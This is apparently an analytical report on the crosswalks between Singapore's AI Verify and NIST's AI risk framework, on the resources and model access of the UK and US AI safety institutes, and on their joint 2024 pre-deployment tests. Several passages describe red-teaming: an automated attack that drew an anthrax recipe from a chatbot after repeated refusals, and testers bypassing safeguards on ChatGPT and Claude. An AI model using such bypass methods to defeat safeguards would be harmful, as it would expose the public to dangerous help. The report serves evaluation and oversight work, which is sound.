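| Reproducibility 3.2.1, 3.11.1, 3.14.1 | Checks data quality, compares inputs and outputs between training runs, monitors the live system | Weak: technical practice for one system |
| Safety 4.1.1, 4.3.1 | Submits a risk assessment to the people accountable for the system and assigns a reviewer after launch | Close |
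| Security 5.4.1, 5.5, 5.7 | Protects the system during development, use and retirement | Partial: security only |
| Robustness 6.1.1, 6.5 | Keeps data current and representative, plans for attacks on the live system | Weak: technical practice for one system |
| Fairness 7.2, 7.7, 7.8 | Tests for bias and provides a way to report it | Partial: fairness only |
| Data governance 8.3.1 | Assesses compliance with data rules and deals with any problems | Partial: data only |
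| Human agency and oversight 10.1.2 | Organises information for reviewers and other staff | Weak: supports oversight but sets no policy |
| Organisational considerations 12.1 | Nothing, because the item was still "in development" | None |

Safety 4.1.1 is the best match. It requires the company to send a written assessment to those accountable for the system, such as a governance committee, and to record why it chose its controls. This is a procedure for managing AI risk in the sense of GOVERN 1, and it produces a document that an auditor can read.

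But even Safety 4.1.1 applies to one system at a time, whereas GOVERN 1 is about the whole organisation. A careful team could complete all sixteen existing items for the loan model while the rest of the company used AI with no policy. A company could also have excellent policies and still not compare the data between training runs, because its policies deal with that risk in another way.

The choice of items is also debatable. Accountability 9.1.1 covered adapting the organisation's structures, lines of communication and rules, or creating new ones. It seems closer to GOVERN 1 than most of the seventeen references, but the crosswalk lists it beside GOVERN 4, on culture, and GOVERN 5, on engagement with people outside the team. The two agencies didn't publish their reasons, so a user can't tell whether they considered it for GOVERN 1.

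The unwritten item might not have filled the gap. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (June 2024) compared AI Verify with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It matched item 12.1 with the standard's controls on resources, such as data, computing and staff, but matched the controls on AI policy with item 12.7.

### The crosswalk of May 2025

IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in May, is the second crosswalk, for generative AI, promised in the June 2024 fact sheet. It matches the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which NIST published in 2024 as a companion to its framework, with a new edition of Singapore's AI Verify that covers generative AI as well as older types of model. The profile suggests actions against risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

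The new table has 212 rows, one for each action listed in NIST's profile, compared with 19 in the 2023 crosswalk. GOVERN 1 alone has 20 rows. Three of them refer to a new AI Verify item on the organisation's overall AI policy, including acceptable uses and how often to review the policy. This fills the most obvious gap in the 2023 row for GOVERN 1. Some of the other new items use NIST terms such as "AI actors" and "TEVV" (test, evaluation, verification and validation), which suggests that IMDA changed its framework partly to fit NIST's.

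The new AI Verify has five technical tests, three of which work for generative AI. All three use benchmarks, and two also use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The crosswalk now includes all three, but only 11 of its 212 rows refer to any of them. The other 201 rows are entirely about processes and documents.

More rows do not always make the matches more precise. The table matches nineteen NIST actions to the same AI Verify item, Accountability 9.10.1, which is about getting feedback from outside the development team. It still gives no reasons for its matches and no measure of how well two items fit.

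All 212 actions in the table have at least one counterpart in AI Verify. Coverage is much poorer in the other direction, as 54 of the new AI Verify's 112 items (counting each numbered process as one) do not appear in the crosswalk.

| AI Verify principle | Items | With a NIST counterpart | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Explainability | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 12 | 0 | 12 |
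| Safety | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Security | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Robustness | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Fairness | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Data governance | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Accountability | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Inclusive growth and well-being | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 112 | 58 | 54 |

Only six of the 54 are explained simply by not applying to generative AI. Reproducibility is the most striking absence, because eleven of the nineteen rows in the 2023 crosswalk cited it. IMDA had moved some of its content elsewhere, and monitoring a live system, for instance, now comes under robustness. The rest is mostly about keeping records of how a model was built and run, so that someone else could repeat the process.

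The other gaps include all four safety items on backup systems and plans for failure, and the item on having a model reviewed by people who didn't train it. The profile may lack a matching action, NIST's main framework may cover the subject instead, or IMDA may have thought another AI Verify item fitted better, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that NIST considers the item unimportant. Whatever the reason, the crosswalk gives a company that has followed only NIST's profile no starting point for nearly half of AI Verify.

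Another problem is that four rows about generative AI refer to fairness items that AI Verify marks as applying only to traditional AI. A company that used only the generative items in the checklist would miss these fairness items.

Crosswalks also go out of date. In the 2023 crosswalk, "Transparency 1.1.1" meant following data protection guidance. In the current AI Verify checklist, that item is 1.3.1, and 1.1.1 is a policy on communicating with consumers, so anyone using the two together will look up the wrong item. NIST's framework is about to change too. According to a revision notice now included in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST deletes or rewrites GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity, the eleven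 AI Verify references that the crosswalk lists beside it will need to be reviewed.

### Whether crosswalks save money

Singapore's MDDI said in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023) that the crosswalk would reduce compliance costs. IMDA (2023) called it an important step towards harmonising frameworks so that companies would spend less on meeting several sets of requirements.

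Neither announcement estimates the savings, and none of the official documents on the two crosswalks reports a measured saving or names a company that has used them. FPF wrote that the practical relevance of the 2023 crosswalk for companies in both countries "cannot be overstated", but did not name a user either. This is a common weakness in the field. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that few resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.

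The savings may be modest because both frameworks are voluntary. A company that uses neither has no compliance costs to cut. The crosswalk can help only companies that want to use both, perhaps because their customers expect it.

Even for those companies, some of the savings come from the overlap between the frameworks rather than from the crosswalk. Suppose the lender would need 300 hours to work through NIST's framework from scratch, but 200 if it reused its AI Verify documents. The overlap saves 100 hours. If the lender's staff could find the reusable documents in 20 hours on their own, or in 5 with the crosswalk, the crosswalk saves 15 hours. It would save much more if the staff would otherwise have missed the overlap. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones.

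IMDA could test the crosswalk fairly cheaply by taking a group of companies that had finished AI Verify, giving half of them the crosswalk and asking all of them to work through NIST's framework. It could then compare the hours each half spent and the gaps an independent reviewer found in their work. The review matters because a company can save a lot of time by treating a weak match as a complete one.

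### What a match proves

A crosswalk would not show that a company that satisfies one framework also satisfies the other, even if both frameworks had pass marks. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 60 satisfy Safety 4.1.1, 50 satisfy GOVERN 1 and 40 satisfy both. A company that satisfies the safety item then has a 67% chance of satisfying GOVERN 1, compared with 50% for a company picked at random. Satisfying the Singaporean item is therefore useful evidence of satisfying the American one, but not proof, because a third of the companies that satisfy the first would fail the second.

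A crosswalk could specify how the items it links are related, and NIST has published advice on how to do so. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) covers cybersecurity and privacy, but its argument applies equally well to AI. If a table records only that two items are related, readers can't tell whether the items are equivalent, whether they merely overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other. According to the paper, such tables save people "a little time" by directing them to material that may be relevant, but users still have to read both documents. Both AI Verify crosswalks record only that items are related.

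Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025) provides a better table, comparing the same NIST profile with a private set of security and privacy controls. It labels its first link "intersects with", meaning that the two items overlap but are not the same, and gives the link a numerical strength. NIST and IMDA could add such labels to their own tables without changing either framework.

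However, labels would not determine what result is good enough. AI Verify's robustness test is now very similar to the one the bank devised for its chatbot, and in both the company sets the details and the acceptable score. The crosswalk pairs this AI Verify test with one of NIST's actions on measurement. The bank could tick "yes" at 94% while an American customer wanted 97%, and both could be following the crosswalk correctly.

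Defenders of crosswalks can fairly reply that the tables were never presented as proof of any of this. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, which lists both, warns that a listing does not imply that either framework comprehensively covers the other. The stated aim of the 2025 crosswalk is only to help organisations align their work with the two countries' recommendations. On this view, crosswalks are meant to save duplicated work. If the lender has already written a risk assessment for AI Verify, it should be able to adapt that document for NIST's framework instead of writing a new one, using the table to see where to start.

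The reply is a better defence of the tables than of the publicity. MDDI announced that the two governments had made their frameworks "interoperable". The word is fair if it requires only that some work can be reused, but misleading if readers take it to mean that a company that completes one framework has completed both, since 54 items are unmatched.

The tables may also have helped the agencies. To fill in a row, officials have to find out what their counterparts mean by a word such as "robustness", and they can use that knowledge later when they plan tests. Japan's AI safety institute made comparing terms a separate step, publishing a crosswalk of terminology with NIST in April 2024 and one of concepts five months later.

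### NIST's crosswalks to international standards

NIST also lists crosswalks between its framework and several ISO/IEC documents, most of which come from outside government. NIST made the first crosswalk in January 2023, for the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management. INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, produced a revised version in August 2025 and has made crosswalks for three other ISO/IEC documents. Microsoft provided the one for ISO/IEC 42001.

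Since AI Verify has its own crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, a company can also match the two national frameworks through the international standard. This route becomes more attractive as more countries write frameworks, because each framework needs only one crosswalk to the standard instead of one to every other framework. However, it is less precise than a direct crosswalk, because an AI Verify item and a NIST category may overlap with different parts of the same ISO/IEC control and have nothing in common with each other.

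Another advantage of ISO/IEC 42001 is that an independent auditor can certify a company to it, which neither national framework offers. But the certificate covers how the company manages AI and doesn't show how a particular model behaves under test.

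## What the technical institutes contribute

Technical institutes can test how a model behaves under attack, which officials cannot learn by reading and comparing frameworks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, four specialists at UK AISI tried to get a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused when they asked for the ingredients in various ways. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions, and it eventually produced a list of materials with step-by-step instructions.

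Few ministries employ people who can do this work, and they are hard to hire. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, but many of its staff turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, described the same problem to Congress. He wants an organisation that can attract talented people for "tours of duty" in government. A specialised institute is more likely to attract such people than a general department, because it can offer them the work they are good at.

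An institute also gives foreign governments a counterpart for their own testers. If British and American testers disagree about whether an answer counts as a working recipe, they can discuss it without waiting for their ministers.

### What an institute needs

The anthrax test shows roughly what expertise an institute needs to be much use to a partner. It needs someone who can write the attacking algorithm and someone who knows enough microbiology to judge the recipe, because a confidently written recipe that doesn't work is much less dangerous than one that does.

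The testers then need a test suite, meaning a set of tasks and the software that runs and scores them. Partners can easily share it. The AI Security Institute gives away many of its evaluation tools, including Inspect, so a new institute can start with the same software as an experienced one.

Computing power is harder to share, and long tests use a lot of it. One of UK AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. If an institute had 50 such tasks and gave four versions of a model ten attempts at each, it would run 2,000 attempts. At a hypothetical $100 per attempt, the evaluation would cost $200,000, and forty such evaluations would cost $8 million. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of various sizes by May 2026, and Congress gives it $10 million a year for all its work.

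Institutes need secure facilities because a successful test can produce dangerous material, such as a usable recipe or a way into a hospital's computers. A partner without a safe place to keep it will probably receive only a summary.

The last requirement is access to the model. Money alone can't buy it before release, since the developer decides who sees an unreleased model.

### Money, staff and powers

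UK AISI is by far the better resourced of the two best-documented institutes, with £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. Published comparisons with the British institute therefore differ. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the British budget at about eight times the American one.

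| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, within the Department of Commerce |
| Yearly funding | £66 million (about $88 million), before the new £120 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's total |
| Known agreements with developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
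| Power over developers | None | None |

The difference in funding may affect results. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That is weak evidence about skill, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately. Transformer also writes that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. A bill before Congress would double CAISI's funding to $20 million, but the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

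In Singapore, several bodies share the jobs that UK AISI does by itself. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University is the country's AI safety institute. IMDA develops AI Verify and signed the memorandum with Microsoft, while its parent ministry, MDDI, signed the one with Anthropic. A university centre can probably hire researchers and publish their work more easily than a ministry can, but it may have more difficulty receiving secrets from a foreign government. A partner that wants to test a model with Singapore may also have to deal with more than one office.

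Australia's newer institute opened in 2026. The ministers Ayres and Charlton announced that it would monitor and test emerging capabilities, risks and harms, and share what it learns. The British helped before it opened, when Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders.

An institute smaller than Britain's can still be a useful partner. Britain offered computing capacity to Canada's institute, Korea's institute plans to work on standards, and Japan's has compared terminology with NIST. But an institute that only compares terminology will learn little about how a new model behaves.

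### New names and changed mandates

The UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in 2025, but the institute's work is broader than the new name implies. UK AISI still studies alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and control (how people can oversee systems that don't). Its other examples of research include cyber misuse and the use of AI to influence people's views, but not fairness, which AI Verify covers. IMDA would therefore probably find UK AISI a better partner for testing dangerous capabilities than for testing bias.

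The United States renamed its institute CAISI on 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk, and changed its purpose more explicitly. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified in the name of national security. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists the institute's new tasks. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign adversaries' AI systems, including for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave.

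Much of the testing continued. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes Obernolte as saying that the institute had "many of the same functions" under both administrations. British and American testers still share an interest in cyber, biological and chemical risks, so these are the obvious subjects for joint work.

Two of CAISI's tasks could make a foreign partner cautious: guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. If a foreign institute shows CAISI a draft testing requirement, CAISI may have to oppose it. The risk is smaller for Singapore than for the EU because Singapore's frameworks are voluntary, but it would grow if Singapore made any of their tests compulsory for American companies.

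In autumn 2026 CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order required American agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost the same as those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the renaming seems to have changed little beyond the vocabulary.

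### How access to models works

Institutes can test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download and run them. For example, CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Institutes can also test closed models after release, as any customer could, but UK AISI and CAISI both need the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release.

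The type of access testers get matters as much as when they get it. Suppose a model refuses 98 out of 100 requests to carry out a cyber-attack and succeeds at the other two. Its 2% score could mean that it is bad at hacking or that it is good at refusing. If the developer supplies a version without safeguards and it succeeds 60 times, the testers know that the public depends heavily on the safeguards, and they have a reason to find out how long those take to bypass. UK AISI took about six hours to bypass the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips.

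Developers frequently supply CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from elsewhere in the US government may take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

Accounts of UK AISI's access conflict. The New York Times reports that companies don't tell the institute's researchers how they train and create the top models. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if, for instance, companies explain their safety measures but not their training data. The difference is important because testers who know how a company trained a model can better guess where it will fail.

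CAISI reached its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover research as well as evaluations before and after release. The same month, the Department of Commerce removed a section of its website about these three agreements without explaining why, according to Transformer.

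UK AISI has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, Reuters reported. The benefits were clearest in April 2026, when it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Testers in Canada, Australia and Singapore could learn from British work on a model they could not test themselves. Good access can therefore make an institute a more valuable partner, provided its contract with the developer lets it share what it finds.

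Australia has also negotiated directly with the companies. Anthropic (2026) signed a memorandum with the Australian government on 31 March and described the commitment to work with Australia's institute as central to the agreement. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), Anthropic will share findings on capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations, similar to its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Microsoft three weeks later.

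A foreign institute with a signed agreement with an American company could still lose access to the company's models because of a US government decision. Transformer reports that the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, and that officials later pressed for access to reopen.

### Singapore's agreements with companies

Under a memorandum signed on 12 June 2026, IMDA and Microsoft will carry out technical research, share information, and develop a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models, according to TechNode Global. The research includes agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and new evaluation methods, tools and benchmarks. IMDA argued that earlier access would let trusted partners strengthen their defences before attackers could use a model against them, The Straits Times reported. However, the framework comes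 before any access, and Microsoft can't promise access to other developers' models.

Anthropic does own its models, so its memorandum of 14 October with MDDI looks more promising. It provides for technical exchanges to evaluate models for safety and security, and for work on building skills and adopting AI responsibly. But Koh (2026) reports in *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, said Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models. He added that any organisation can apply to Anthropic's cyber verification programme. Singapore therefore lacks the early access that UK AISI had to Mythos.

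Singapore can get direct contact with the people who built the models from Anthropic. If IMDA finds that a model gives safe answers in English and dangerous ones in Malay, Anthropic can investigate the cause and change the model, but NIST can do neither. Sellitto also said that Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could. Under a direct arrangement, Singapore could hear about an incident from the company involved, without relying on another government that might be bound to keep it secret.

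A company has commercial reasons to cooperate that a partner government doesn't. Anthropic opened an office in Singapore on the day it signed, and Singaporeans use Claude heavily for the country's population. OpenAI's memorandum with Singapore is more commercial, covering applied AI, skills and wider use. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to it, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. That is more than two and a half times UK AISI's yearly budget, though OpenAI may spend it over several years and little of it may relate to safety.

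Anthropic knows more about Claude than any government does, but its information is less reliable because it sells Claude and can choose which results to mention. A partner institute knows less but has no product to sell. Ideally, Singapore would use the company's information to decide what to test and the partner's results to check the company's claims.

Singapore also has a financial interest in Anthropic. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in the company in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round five months later. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that this has influenced any test, but the government now benefits when Anthropic does well. The chair of UK AISI, Ian Hogarth, faced a smaller version of the same problem and sold his Anthropic shares after joining the institute.

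### Joint research and staff exchanges

Joint research is easier to organise than joint testing, because researchers can often do it without access to secrets or unreleased models. UK AISI can award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers and hopes to speed up their work around the world. Its Alignment Project, which brings together governments, companies and philanthropists, offers funding and computing power to people studying how to make highly capable systems behave as intended. Greenberg reported that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said progress was too slow and international coordination was necessary.

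Grants suit unequal partners well. A researcher in Canada or Singapore can contribute a new method even if the local institute has no access to frontier models, and every institute can use the method once it is published. Grants do less for an institute's own staff, who learn testing mainly by doing it.

In October 2023, the United States and Singapore planned to expand joint funding for research and education on trustworthy and safe AI through the US National Science Foundation, which funds university research, and AI Singapore, a national research programme. The White House statement on the plan sets no sum, number of projects or deadline, so it gives no standard for judging how much research would be enough.

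The same statement includes a more unusual proposal, that the two governments explore reciprocal certification of AI professionals based on shared standards, tests and benchmarks. An employer in Singapore could then trust an American tester's certificate without examining the tester again. This resembles mutual recognition, applied to people instead of AI systems. It might be an easier place to start, since a tester's qualification stays valid for longer than a test result for a fast-changing model. The two countries would still have to agree on what a competent tester should be able to do.

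Staff exchanges could pass on knowledge that rarely gets into reports, such as which questions to try after a model refuses the first hundred. They are harder for small institutes, because one with 20 testers loses a tenth of its capacity if it sends two abroad for a year, while one with 100 loses a fiftieth. The visitor may need a security clearance, and the host's contracts with developers may bar foreigners from working on the most interesting models. Short visits like Leung's avoid most of these problems, but a visitor can't learn much about how to run a test in a few days.

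### Whether testers without powers can be independent

Critics object that an institute without regulatory powers depends on the companies it is supposed to examine. Each company decides which models to hand over, how early and in what form. If the institute publishes something embarrassing, the company can make the next model available later or not at all. Even honest testers may word a report more gently so that they can test the next model.

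Companies' choice of which models to submit could also distort the results. Suppose companies build ten models, three of which have a serious flaw, and submit all seven sound models but only one of the flawed ones. The institute tests these eight models perfectly and finds a flaw in 12.5% of them, although the true figure is 30%. Better tests wouldn't correct this error, because the institute never receives the other two flawed models.

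Even when the testers find a serious problem, the company can ignore it. Transformer notes that nobody in the American government or at the leading companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI can test models but can't set compulsory standards, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

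The usual defence of institutes that can't punish companies is that companies share more with them as a result. A developer that gives CAISI a model without safeguards is handing over its product in the most dangerous form. If CAISI could fine the developer for what the model then did, the company's lawyers would probably advise against sharing it. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, said that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back. The argument applies to foreign partners too. A company has less to fear from British testers telling Singaporean ones about a weakness if neither institute can use the information to penalise it.

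Some evidence supports this reply. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested and still gets access to new ones, which would be surprising if companies routinely punished testers for bad news. OpenAI has also asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But companies may tolerate these findings because they can fix the problems quietly. UK AISI keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't check whether any of its findings has seriously hurt a company.

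A case in which an institute advised a company to delay an important release would provide stronger evidence. The reply to the critics would look strong if the company delayed and kept supplying models to the institute, but the critics would have an example to support their view if the company released the model anyway or stopped cooperating.

The reply is also much less useful to governments that have no access to begin with. Singapore's institute can't punish Anthropic either, yet Singapore doesn't get unreleased models early. Lacking the power to punish evidently isn't enough, and companies also seem to look for skill, political weight or a large market.

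Lawmakers could make access compulsory and leave penalties to another body, which would reduce the institutes' dependence on voluntary access without turning them into regulators. One American draft, the Great American AI Act, would require leading developers to have a licensed auditor, but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISI would oversee the licences. As of summer 2026, the draft's sponsors had not formally introduced it. Such a law would help foreign partners only if it also allowed the results to be shared abroad.

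Pressure on the institutes may also come from their own governments. The British government expects up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic for a separate biosecurity initiative, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), so ministers may want to stay on good terms with the companies whose models UK AISI tests. In the United States, the administration planned in October 2026 to move three senior officials from CAISI to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News reported a month later that the centre had no permanent director. Some critics feared that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it influence and money. When CAISI publishes nothing about a new model, the public in partner countries can't tell whether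 the testers found no problem or found one they aren't allowed to discuss.

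## How two institutes test a model together: the United States and the United Kingdom

On 19 November 2024, the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and UK AISI published the results of a pre-deployment test, which is done before a model's public release. They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was the first time the two institutes had shared results of this kind, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). A month later they did the same for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The two technical reports are detailed enough for readers to follow a joint test from beginning to end.

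### From consent to publication

A developer has to agree before the two institutes can test its model together. Anthropic and OpenAI had done so in their memoranda with US AISI, and UK AISI already had its own access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that UK AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. US AISI also planned to work with UK AISI on safety feedback to the companies, so both companies had reason to expect the institutes to share their findings.

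The developer then gives the testers access for a limited period, though neither technical report gives the number of days. The testers' version may differ from the one the public gets. OpenAI supplied a version of o1 that did not have all the safeguards planned for the release, and this version had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers.

The institutes also have to divide the work. Their tests of Claude covered four subjects: biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their tests of o1 covered all but safeguards. Both institutes worked on almost every subject, but with different tasks, and they helped each other with methods and with interpreting the results. In biology, only the American results are public. UK AISI withheld its own without giving a reason, though an obvious one is that the details could help someone cause harm.

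Many of the tasks tested the model as an agent. In a typical cyber task, the testers ask the model to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters, hidden on a target computer. The testing software sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model proposes a command. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual computer, sends back the result and prompts the model again. This continues until the model submits the right flag or reaches the message limit, which US AISI set at 100 per attempt. US AISI ran these tasks with Inspect, free software from UK AISI, so the two institutes shared some infrastructure even where they used different tasks.

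In the tests of Claude, staff first ran the model on a separate set of practice tasks and read the results to look for faults in the test that were holding the model back (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They corrected these faults and then ran the full set. With o1, faults remained after the full run, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. Without this work, a test can badly underestimate a model. In some of UK AISI's cyber tasks, for example, Claude found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. UK AISI found these cases by hand and counted them as correct.

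The main score for the cyber tasks counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would solve a task 65% of the time. This generous scoring makes sense for hacking because an attacker can usually see at once whether an attempt has worked and, if not, try again.

The testers also run the same tasks on reference models, similar models that the public can already use, to gauge what the new model would add. If the new model solves 36% of the tasks and a model that has been available for months solves 29%, releasing the new one probably doesn't change much. The reference models for Claude were its predecessor and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. For o1, the institutes added the upgraded Claude to this group.

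These comparisons aren't entirely fair. In the first test, the institutes tuned their software to get the best performance from the two Claude models, which put OpenAI's at a disadvantage. They accepted this because they mainly wanted to avoid underestimating the new model.

Finally, the institutes shared their findings with each developer before the model's release and published them afterwards. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, four weeks before the institutes published their results. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published those results on 18 December. The reports don't describe what either company changed in response.

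### What the tests found

The table gives the main scores, with the best score of any reference model in brackets.

| Subject and institute | Tasks | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, US | 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber, UK: "technical non-expert" level | From a set of 47, of which 32 were private | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Cyber, UK: "apprentice" level | From the same set | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
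| AI development, US | 9 machine-learning projects | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering, UK | From a set of 14 mixed tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning, UK | From the same set | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

On UK AISI's scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. In the machine-learning projects, the model had to improve another AI model, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means the model matched the best human result.

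The biology test consisted of 1,166 multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, which PhD-level experts had also answered. Claude did much worse than the experts at planning multi-step cloning work, correcting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It did about as well as them at reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use specialist software. A test without the software would have made the model look much less capable than it is when a biologist uses it with that software.

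US AISI improved the biology test for o1 by rewriting five groups of 40 questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of picking one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that models had sometimes found the answer by eliminating the wrong choices. Some of o1's new mistakes were tiny. For example, the automatic marking counted a length of 380 as wrong because the correct answer was 379.

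When Claude failed every attempt at a cyber task, UK AISI sometimes had a human tester give it hints to find out how much help it needed. An automatic score would show only a zero for one task for practitioners and experts, although Claude consistently found two of the three weaknesses in the target. It couldn't complete the central part even with extra hints.

US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that both institutes could usually get past the version of the safeguards they tested. Earlier research had found the same with other AI systems.

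The institutes wrote that their results do not indicate whether either model is safe or suitable for release. They covered few subjects, spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, and expected users to discover better techniques than theirs. Some of the gaps in the table are also very small. The American cyber scores for Claude and its best rival differ by one challenge out of 40, and the British apprentice scores for Claude and its predecessor appear to differ by one task out of 14.

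Later models have surpassed all these scores. In 2024 the upgraded Claude failed all eight British tasks that required apprentice-level skill or better in planning or carrying out a cyber-attack. Less than two years later, UK AISI's tests showed that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. The 2024 reports are useful as a record of method, but they can't be used to judge what a current model can do.

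### When the institutes disagree

The two institutes reached nearly opposite conclusions about o1's hacking skills. o1 beat every reference model by at least ten percentage points in the American test, but it trailed the upgraded Claude by ten or eleven points at both levels in the British one.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of this. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that o1 solved every American challenge that any other model had solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. Fifteen of the 40 American challenges were about cryptography, which is not one of the nine skills UK AISI uses to classify its tasks. Seen alone, the American results would have made o1 look like a clear advance in hacking, and the British results would have made it look like a step backwards. With both, the institutes could conclude more accurately that o1 was roughly level with existing models except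 in cryptography (US AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*).

This is the best argument for having two institutes test a model with different tasks. But neither institute repeated the other's work, so neither could catch the other's mistakes. MLex called the testing "parallel" and put "joint" in quotation marks. That seems fair, although the institutes planned the work together and discussed what the results meant.

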